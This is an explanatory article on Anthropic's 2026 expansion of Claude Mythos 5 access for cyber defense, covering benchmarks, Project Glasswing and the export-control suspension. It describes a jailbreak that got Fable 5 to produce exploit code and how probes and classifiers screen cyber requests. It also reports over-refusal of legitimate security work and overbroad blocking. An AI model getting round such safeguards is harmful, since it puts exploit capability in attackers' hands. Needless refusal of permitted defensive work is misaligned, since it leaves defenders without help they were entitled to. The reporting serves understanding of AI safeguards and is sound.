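# Anthropic's August 2026 expansion of access to Claude Mythos 5 for cyber defense

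## What did Anthropic announce on 21 August 2026?

On 21 August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, announced four steps to bring the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them, and until then Anthropic had limited it to a small vetted group. Those users belonged to Project Glasswing, a program for securing critical software that began in April 2026 with roughly 50 partners. Anthropic added about 150 more in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

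Anthropic explained its reasoning for the steps in the announcement, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). It argued that the riskiest behavior occurs when someone has direct access to a model, because a malicious user can then try to steer it toward harm. A person who receives only a finished result, such as a security alert or a patch (a correction to the code), has much less opportunity to misuse the model. Two of the four steps therefore give people Mythos 5's output without letting them type instructions to it.

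Claude Security, which Anthropic's customers use to scan their own code for flaws, switched to Mythos 5 the same day. It had been in public beta for companies on the Claude Enterprise plan since 30 April, when it ran on the less capable Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026). Customers pay for the scans as ordinary usage, with no separate fee. Mythos 5 does only the scanning. To repair a flaw, an engineer opens Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and uses whatever models the company already has there. A person must approve every patch.

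Anthropic also said it was working with security vendors to build Mythos 5 into their products. Firms such as CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Wiz had been embedding Opus 4.7 since the spring, and hospitals, utilities and banks already run tools of this kind. Customers would use an interface made for one task, with Mythos 5 running in the background. Anthropic gave the example of a repair tool that might show a list of suggested patches and offer no way to ask for an attack. It described this work as early and gave no date for the first product.

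Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund (0xDAF) holds $35 million in prepaid credits for using Claude models. The credits go to organizations that help open-source maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after software that anyone may use and copy. Anthropic planned to start with a few large pilot grants and to name the recipients within weeks.

The remaining step concerned the Cyber Verification Program, through which Anthropic loosens its cyber safeguards for security professionals it has vetted. Participants prompt models directly, but in August the program covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's post was slightly unclear about when this would change. In the summary, Anthropic said it would broaden permissions on Opus and Sonnet in the coming weeks, with access to Mythos-class models "to follow", but in a longer passage it said some Mythos-class access would also arrive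 within those weeks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* adopted the cautious interpretation that Mythos-class access would come later.

### What changed that day

Only the scanning was live on 21 August, as TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reported that day. The fund had money but no named recipients, and the partner products and wider verification program were still plans.

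| Group | Before 21 August | From 21 August | Promised for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing members | Direct use of Mythos 5 | No change | More members, chosen with the US government among protectors of critical infrastructure |
| Claude Enterprise customers | Claude Security scans on an Opus model | Scans on Mythos 5, without direct access to it | Nothing specific |
| Customers of security vendors | Products built on Opus | No change | Products with Mythos 5 in the background |
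| Vetted security professionals | Opus and Sonnet with fewer blocks | No change | Fewer blocks still, then Mythos-class access |
| Open-source maintainers | $4 million in donations to open-source security bodies; credits and scanning help through Glasswing | A $35 million credit fund for organizations that help them | Pilot grants |
| Everyone else | Fable 5 and other public models, with safeguards on cyber work | No change | Nothing specific |

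The expansion, then, first helped companies on one business plan secure their own code. Under the product's terms in Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, customers may not scan open-source projects outside their company's codebase. A bank could use Mythos 5 to scan its payment system, but could not scan an unrelated project as a public service. Maintainers got a more direct offer on 8 October, when Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up.

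Anthropic's documentation directs anyone who wants Mythos scans to the Enterprise product. Mboizi (2026), in the trade-press article *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, instead wrote that customers reach Mythos 5 through the Claude Security plugin, a separate tool that runs inside Claude Code on the models in the user's own account.

### From flaw to patch

Understanding the rest of the subject requires a few security terms, which are easiest to learn from an invented example. Suppose a volunteer maintains CalRead, a small open-source library that reads calendar invitations, and several thousand clinics use it on their booking servers. Every invitation starts with a number giving the length of its title, and CalRead uses that number without checking it. If an invitation has a 20-character title but gives the length as 5,000, CalRead also reads the next 4,980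 characters in the server's memory, which may be fragments of other patients' appointments. The server then sends an automatic confirmation that quotes the "title", including any such fragments.

The misplaced trust in that number is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker could use. An *exploit* is the code or method that uses the flaw. In this example, it is a doctored invitation and perhaps a short script that sends it repeatedly and collects the replies. A vulnerability can exist in a program for years before anyone writes an exploit for it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) uses *zero-day* to mean a flaw that the software's developers do not yet know about. The name refers to the number of days the developers have had to fix it.

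Now a model reads CalRead's code and flags the faulty line. The finding is still only a candidate, Anthropic's (2026) term on its public dashboard for a crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked. Checking it is called *triage*, which means establishing whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and what to deal with first. The booking server might already reject long titles before CalRead sees them, in which case the clinics are safe, or somebody might already have reported the same line. Outside security firms do much of this work for the open-source flaws that Claude finds through Anthropic's own program. Triage can take longer than the search. Mboizi quotes the engineer Nikos Baxevanis, who wrote after an AI-assisted scan of the software that runs the Ethereum network that most of the effort went into "telling the real bugs from the ones that just looked real".

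Triage also determines *severity*. In Claude Security, a flaw is critical if anyone can exploit it over the network, with no login, no action by a victim and no special conditions, and can both read and change data. The CalRead flaw meets all of these conditions except that the attacker can't change data, only read the fragments, so it would rate as high. If the same mistake were behind a login and leaked only a few harmless fields, Anthropic's scale would rate it as medium. Severity therefore depends on the setting as well as the flaw, and people can disagree about it. Anthropic's dashboard can show three separate ratings of one finding, from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer.

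A *CWE* number (Common Weakness Enumeration) identifies a type of mistake. For example, reading past the end of a piece of data is CWE-125 in any program. A *CVE* number (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifies a single flaw in a particular piece of software, so a clinic's technician can look up whether the installed version of CalRead has it. The code-hosting site GitHub issues a similar record, the GitHub Security Advisory. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) quoted Anthropic's figures for 22 May: of the 97 flaws that Anthropic knew maintainers had patched, 88 had a CVE number or a GitHub advisory.

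Whoever found the flaw must then decide whom to tell. Publishing it immediately would warn the clinics but also alert attackers. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the maintainer privately, allows a fixed time for a repair and then publishes. The deadline keeps the maintainer from ignoring the report indefinitely. Anthropic has used a 90-day limit, so if it had reported the CalRead flaw on 1 September 2026, the deadline would have been 30 November. For reports made from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the target to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or to the release of a patch if that comes sooner. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days.

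The patch for CalRead is a line or two of code that compares the declared length with the real one and rejects the invitation if they differ. Each clinic is protected only once it installs the patch, and meanwhile an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Under its new policy, Anthropic therefore generally withholds full technical details for another 30 days after a patch is released.

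The doctored invitation is also the simplest example of *dual use*. A tester at the outside firm needs one to prove that the flaw is real, the maintainer needs one to confirm that the patch works, and a thief would use the same file. Because a filter can't identify the requester from the file alone, Anthropic sorts requests by how often they have a legitimate purpose. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* sets out the rules that applied to those models before the August announcement. The rules prohibited ransomware and mass data theft, even for members of the Cyber Verification Program. They classed exploiting a vulnerability as high-risk dual use, which Anthropic blocked by default but could allow for vetted defenders.

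*Safety classifiers* do the blocking. They are separate AI systems that check for likely misuse and stop the main model from answering. They make mistakes, and may block the CalRead maintainer's good-faith request for a test file or miss a harmful request that a patient attacker has reworded.

### Mythos, Fable, Opus and Sonnet

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released together on 9 June 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is the version for the general public. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a rival system, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 is the version with the cyber safeguards lifted. A Glasswing member who asked it for the doctored invitation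 could get one, but the same request to Fable 5 would go to Opus 4.8, whose own safeguards block exploit work by default.

"Mythos-class" is Anthropic's term for models at this level of ability, including Fable. The first was Claude Mythos Preview, which Glasswing's partners received in April. Mythos 5 replaced it at less than half the price, and Anthropic rated it comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases.

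Opus and Sonnet are older lines that anyone can use. Opus is more capable, and Sonnet is cheaper. In June Anthropic ranked Opus 4.8 directly below its Mythos-class models, but the ranking can change because each line gets new versions on its own schedule. Claude Opus 5, which came out after Fable 5, is cheaper to run and better at many tasks, according to the article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anthropic has continued to release one model under two names. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that Fable 5.1 was open to all while Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the same arrangement for the new versions on 9 November. As of December 2026, vetted security professionals, including individual researchers and open-source maintainers, can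 apply for both Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

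## How good is Mythos at finding and exploiting software flaws?

When Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, it was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting software flaws. Its lead in finding them was smaller, and people still dispute it.

Published tests measure different skills, and a model can be good at one and mediocre at another. Some tests measure whether a model can find a flaw, and others whether it can build an exploit for one. Serious intrusions also require a third skill, *chaining*, which means combining several steps. In the CalRead example, one leaked fragment might contain a staff password, which the attacker could use to log in to the clinic's network and work toward the medical records.

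### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tests whether models can chain attack steps together on simulated networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", is a company network that can be completely taken over in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, which test single skills and which no model could solve before April 2025.

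A newer version did better a month later. Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) that it took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10. The research group Epoch AI says in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Glasswing's partners had this stronger version. Some early comparisons that put Mythos Preview level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tested the weaker one.

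Mythos 5 did not clearly outperform its predecessor on these simulations. AISI tested early versions of the model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes the institute's conclusions. Mythos 5 matched its predecessor's 6 out of 10 on the company network but never completed Cooling Tower, where it reached two of seven milestones. AISI drew no strong conclusion from the Cooling Tower result about attacks on industrial systems.

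These networks are easier to attack than many real ones. AISI starts the model inside the network and gives it an objective, so the model doesn't have to choose a target or break in. The simulation records suspicious activity, but there are no defenders to respond to it, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm.

AISI has since built a harder version, "Doing Life", with antivirus software on every machine, outdated protocols switched off and protection against tampering with network traffic. As of June 2026, no model had got past step 21 of 23, which Mythos 5 reached more consistently than the others. AISI judged that Mythos 5 could attack a small company network with weak security once it had access. Doing Life still has no security team that might notice an intruder and lock the stolen account, so the results don't show how Mythos would do against an active defense.

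### Flaws in Firefox and at Cloudflare

Most results from real software concern finding flaws rather than exploiting them. In April 2026, Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that version 150 of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Mythos Preview. Scanning with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Security writer Bruce Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) called 271 "an extraordinary number". In 2025, Mozilla typically fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month.

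Anthropic presents the Firefox result as a more than tenfold increase over Opus 4.6, but Mozilla's search method changed as well as the model. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the company first fixed a set of bugs that Anthropic had sent it, then built its own *harness*, software that directs a model where to look, lets it run tests and discards findings it can't reproduce. Mozilla ran many copies in parallel, each searching a particular file. Opus 4.6 also found an "impressive amount" of unknown flaws using this harness, before Mythos Preview replaced it. Mozilla credits both better models and better harnesses, and doesn't say how many flaws Opus 4.6 would have found in the same code with the same effort.

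Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary behavior, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw, whether or not anyone has built an exploit. Mozilla generally bases the rating on the kind of crash a flaw causes, and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit it. Firefox also runs each website in a *sandbox*, a process with little access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually needs several flaws to take over the machine. Mozilla's logs showed Mythos Preview repeatedly trying one route out of the sandbox and failing because of a protection that engineers had added earlier.

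The 271 flaws show that Mythos can find many real mistakes in a heavily tested program. Some had been there for 15 or 20 years. Mozilla thought an elite human researcher could have found any of them, and argued that this was good news because it suggests the supply of flaws is finite.

Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of internet applications, also used Mythos on its own code. By late May it had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its team considered the rate of false alarms better than that of human testers. These figures come from Anthropic, which gave no comparable count for an earlier model.

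Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview compared with other models. Cloudflare ran several leading models through the same harness on more than 50 of its code repositories. The others found "a fair number" of the same bugs, but they tended to stop after describing a promising one, without establishing whether an attacker could use it. Mythos Preview went on to write and run test code, learn from the failures and try again. It could also combine several minor bugs, which might otherwise have been left unfixed, into one serious exploit.

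The model was less dependable in other ways, sometimes refusing legitimate security work and then agreeing to the same work after an irrelevant change. Cloudflare also relied on an extensive setup in which about 50 agents searched at once for narrowly defined problems and a separate agent tried to disprove each finding. Both companies were searching their own source code with their own engineers on hand, advantages that an outsider attacking Cloudflare's private systems would not have.

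### Turning known flaws into exploits

Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, which tests only exploitation. Lee and Brumley published the test in 2026 with Anthropic's support. It covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript code. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build an exploit. Automatic checks award up to 16 points for results ranging from a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. Mythos Preview scored 69%, Opus 4.8 40% and GPT-5.5 34%, according to Anthropic, which switched off its models' safeguards for the test.

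The 78% is the share of available points that Mythos 5 earned over three tries at each flaw, not the share of attacks that succeeded. On a single try, it earned an average of 10.75 out of 16 points, or 67%. It reached the top of the scale on more than half of the flaws. The model starts with a known flaw, so the test doesn't measure how well it finds new ones. Epoch AI also notes that even a complete exploit in this test runs within the browser's sandbox.

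Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported on Mythos's ability to exploit flaws that already had patches. Mythos crashed the machine with 18 of 21 flaws in the core of an operating system and built eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. It also used 18 Firefox security patches to produce eight exploits that could run an attacker's code. Most real attacks use known flaws that companies haven't patched yet, so these results may matter more to an ordinary company than the discovery of new flaws. A clinic that installs updates once a month, for example, would remain exposed for weeks after such an exploit was built.

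Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The gap was hard to see in older tests because both models already scored close to the maximum.

### Can other models find the same flaws?

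Schneier had been impressed by the Firefox number, but by June he was much more critical. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complained that the press had repeated Anthropic's claims until everyone believed that Mythos was better at finding vulnerabilities than other models, "Which is just not true." He also objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust. The post gave none of his own test results, but some evidence supports him.

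Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms, according to Epoch AI. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Its lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI also cites the startup AISLE, which claims that even some small, freely available models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. This is weaker evidence than the curl results, because recognizing a published flaw is easier than finding it in a large codebase.

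The security vendor depthfirst makes a more specific challenge, based on FFmpeg, a common open-source tool for handling audio and video. Anthropic had scanned FFmpeg several hundred times and found multiple flaws, at a computing cost of about $10,000. The vendor then scanned it with older models for about $1,000 and found 12 more. FFmpeg's maintainers applied the vendor's patches, so the flaws appear to be real. The result, according to depthfirst, is due to the harness around the model and the information it supplies about the code.

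depthfirst was promoting a product, and the comparison is not like for like. It doesn't report how many of Mythos's FFmpeg findings its own system would have caught, or how many flaws Mythos would have found inside that system. Still, the result shows that an expensive Mythos search can miss flaws that cheaper models find. Mozilla and Cloudflare, which have no harness to sell in this case, also thought that theirs mattered a great deal.

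Spending also makes the public numbers harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the arrival of Mythos Preview, but also with up to $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if as much had been spent on running them.

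Anthropic's own OSS-Fuzz test comes closer to a fair comparison. Each model gets about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects and must find a flaw with no hint about where it is. A certain kind of crash earns a partial score, and taking control of the program earns the full score. In a separate test on Firefox 147, the models must turn crashes that Opus 4.6 has already found into exploits, with the browser's sandbox removed. The table combines results from Anthropic and from its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1.

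| Model | Found a flaw (OSS-Fuzz) | Took full control (OSS-Fuzz) | Built a working exploit (Firefox 147) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 0 targets | 8.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 targets | 70.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 targets | 88.4% |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 targets | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 targets | 98.0% |

Mythos 5 found more flaws than Opus 4.8, so Schneier's denial looks too sweeping, at least for comparisons with older Claude models. But Anthropic designed and ran the test, which covers only one broad type of flaw, and these results include no other company's models. The advantage in finding flaws also nearly disappeared soon afterward, when the publicly available Opus 5 found them at almost the same rate. Mythos 5 remained much better at building exploits.

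The distinction between finding and exploiting flaws only partly answers the sceptics. Neither Schneier nor depthfirst disputes the exploit results, which are the stronger reason for restricting access to Mythos. But their argument is still a good one for defenders who mainly want a list of flaws to fix, because a cheaper model in a well-built harness may find many of them.

Skill at exploitation does help defenders in one way, because a model that can demonstrate a flaw produces fewer reports for people to investigate and reject. Cloudflare found Mythos Preview's reports clearer, less hedged and easier to triage than those of other models. Epoch AI likewise concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws matter.

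### Where Mythos 5 stands now

By the August announcement, Mythos 5's advantage over Anthropic's public models was mostly in exploiting flaws. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks, and Anthropic attributes Opus 5's cyber skill to general improvement. If that is right, the ability to find flaws will probably keep spreading as ordinary models get better at programming, whether or not their developers intend it.

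Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, 11 days after the announcement. It was no better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws in the OSS-Fuzz test, but it built exploits more reliably. In 410 runs of ExploitBench, it produced 222 complete exploits. Anthropic nevertheless kept it in the lower of two cyber-risk tiers, which covers models that still need human input to complete large-scale operations. The company said the model was getting closer to the upper tier but had not yet shown a new kind of attack.

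In October Anthropic described Opus 5.5, on the support page for the Cyber Verification Program, as "our most capable cyber model yet", even though Mythos is the restricted line. Test scores support that description. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives results for CyScenarioBench, a test by the security company Irregular in which a model must complete an entire cyber operation. Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. On another test, CVE Rediscovery, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% and Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. People using Opus 5.5 with its normal safeguards do not get all of that ability.

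The October description went out of date on 9 November, when Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2. The new model scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench and 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, ahead of Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic left Mythos 5 out of its November results, but that model scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench in June. Unless the test has become much easier since then, Mythos 5 is now well behind. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but Anthropic warns that the two companies' scores come from different tasks, so they are weak evidence of which company is ahead.

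Anthropic has also upgraded Claude Security, which was running on Mythos 5.1 by 1 September and now runs on Mythos 5.2, so the customers who gained Mythos 5 scans in August now use a considerably stronger model.

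## Who could use Mythos before August 2026, and why so few?

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic had chosen about 200 organizations to use Mythos. In June the US government forced it to withdraw the newest version, Mythos 5, from all of them. According to reports, around 100 of them, all American, had access again at the start of July.

### The first 50 members

A misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft blog post about Mythos before Anthropic planned to announce the model. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the draft's warning about coming models that could exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing together, naming eleven outside partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security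 firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

Members could use the model on their own systems and on open-source software, to search for flaws or simulate an attack. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for this work. If only the first 50 or so organizations shared the full amount, each would get about $2 million on average, enough for roughly 200 searches the size of Anthropic's $10,000 search of FFmpeg. After the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model read and $125 per million it wrote.

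Anthropic said that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Its main argument was that other developers would soon have models with similar abilities, and some might not be careful about who used them. Until then, it said, defenders had a chance to find and fix years-old flaws in important software, such as a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running it.

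The CalRead example shows why a head start could matter. If the volunteer maintainer and a thief got the model on the same day, the thief would need only one working exploit, while the maintainer would have to confirm the flaw and write a patch, which several thousand clinics would then have to install. Giving the maintainer access a few months earlier would reduce that disadvantage, provided that the clinics install the patch before the thief gets a comparable model.

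The same reasoning explains why Anthropic began with very large companies. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw in its operating system, the fix can reach hundreds of millions of machines through ordinary updates. Software that a hospital wrote for itself doesn't benefit, because nobody in the program is looking at that code.

Keeping the group small also left fewer accounts for an attacker to steal. Still, Just Security, a site on law and national security, noted reports that a group of unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos. The site welcomed Anthropic's decision to hold the model back, but found it alarming that the government had to rely on a company's goodwill instead of the force of law.

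### The June expansion

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members, based in more than 15 countries. Many came from industries that had little presence in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and computer hardware. Others were companies or nonprofits whose code many other organizations rely on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet security requirements before using the model, so probably fewer than 200 members had working access for a while.

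Anthropic now expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. It was unclear whether defenders would keep their head start for that long, since by Anthropic's account, checking, reporting and patching flaws now took longer than finding them.

In the same post, Anthropic said it thought hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools, and that it was working as fast as it could to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. But that would require safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other AI developer had yet built. The safeguards would have to stop attackers without blocking defenders, which is difficult when both may ask for the same file.

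### Fable 5, a public version without the cyber skills

One week after the 2 June post, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in less than three months.

Anthropic had not found a way to let defenders use Mythos's cyber capabilities while keeping attackers out, so for the time being it blocked nearly all advanced cyber work in Fable 5, regardless of who asked. The public could use the model for programming, analysis and other fields, while Glasswing members could move from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.

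Anthropic's system card describes the blocking as a two-stage process. A *probe*, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity as it works, screens all traffic. It passes suspicious conversations to a second AI model trained to recognize harmful cyber requests, and the two results together determine whether to block the conversation. If it is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers instead on most of Anthropic's interfaces. Anthropic trained the second model on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks devised by its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model does by itself, because those would enable large-scale abuse.

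In Anthropic's runs of ExploitBench, the test of exploit building, these safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Flagging took an average of 27 turns, out of a maximum of 300, so the model could often do some work first. Anthropic still concluded that Fable 5 was nearly identical to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Nobody tried to disguise the request in these runs, so they are weak evidence of how the safeguards would perform against a determined attacker.

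### What the blocking cost defenders

Fable 5's classifiers block three kinds of request, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Some are plainly harmful, such as asking the model to build a chain of exploits. Others are ambiguous, and Anthropic counts searching for vulnerabilities among them, even though it is a defender's most basic task. The classifiers also block many requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would frustrate users.

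The maintainer of CalRead would therefore have gained little from the release. Opus 4.8, the weaker model, would answer a request to look for security flaws in the library. It might also answer a request to find out why the program crashes on long titles, because a crash of that kind can be the first sign of an exploitable flaw.

The launch figure of fewer than 5% of sessions switching to Opus covers all users, including people writing reports or planning lessons. The share must have been much higher for security teams. Users complained that the safeguards were too broad. Anthropic acknowledged the complaints and advised security professionals to apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which would relax the blocks on Opus 4.8 but would not give them access to Mythos 5.

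Businesses also had to let Anthropic keep their Fable and Mythos data for 30 days so it could detect new ways of bypassing the safeguards. A bank that doesn't let outside companies store its code would have to change that policy or use an older model.

### The government steps in

Companies with early access to Mythos had warned that it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Officials in the Trump administration signaled interest in tighter control, and people aligned with Silicon Valley objected. On 2 June, the day of the Glasswing expansion, the White House issued an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government their models before release.

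Ten days later, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The Commerce Department used export controls, Fortune (2026) reported. These rules let the government require a license before sensitive technology goes abroad, and they can treat sharing it with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The order therefore covered foreign nationals working in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

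The letter gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In a demonstration Anthropic had seen, the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

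On 30 June Anthropic gave a fuller account. The report came from researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner. They had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. Anthropic said that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small, inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

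If those comparisons are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. The comparisons come from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from that conclusion, but the list of models is specific enough for anyone with the report to check them. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

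The government had some grounds for concern. Anthropic itself had described Mythos 5 as uniquely attractive to criminals and had said no safeguard could be perfect. In a brief test before the release, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward a *universal jailbreak*, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. Nobody had completed one by the end of June.

The Amazon finding was a much weaker reason to withdraw Mythos 5. The model's users already had the cyber safeguards lifted, so they had no need to jailbreak it. The government may also have worried about foreign organizations holding such a capable model, but Anthropic received no such explanation in the letter. In practice, the defenders Mythos 5 was meant for lost access because of an alarm about the public model.

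Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that one narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every leading developer would stop nearly all new releases. It still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models, under a law that required clear, fair procedures and technical evidence.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* was harsher, calling the decision "entirely arbitrary". The government had not based it on formal testing or an agreed threshold, and acted when customers were already using the models. Transformer also wrote that the administration's poor relationship with Anthropic made its motives hard to judge.

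### Who got Mythos 5 back

The government did not explicitly mention the older Mythos Preview in its ban, and Techzine reported that at least some Glasswing members kept access to it. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received an invitation to join Glasswing but then learned that access was no longer possible. Techzine inferred that Anthropic was deciding case by case, with the export rules in mind.

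On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* cites reports that around 100 got it back. The department's letter mentioned no change for Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026), so for a few days some users had access to the more dangerous version while the public version remained off.

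Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Exporting them no longer required a license, according to his notice, which Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic maintained that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. If so, the classifier made the model somewhat less useful to defenders for a very small gain in safety, though it did allow the model to return.

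Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for scoring jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily it can be discovered. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparisons hold. Such a scale might have given officials something to consult on 12 June, though they would not have been obliged to use it.

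When the export controls ended, access to Mythos 5 did not immediately return to the old membership. On 30 June Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to the wider group of Glasswing partners, American and foreign. The government still had a say in who used the model, even though the formal license requirement had ended.

The government also pressed OpenAI, asking it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. In early August the administration reportedly completed its framework for advanced models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the arrangement voluntary "in name only".

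The framework was still secret in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also called it a de facto licensing system. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for an agency like ENISA, which could not check whether the framework allowed it access.

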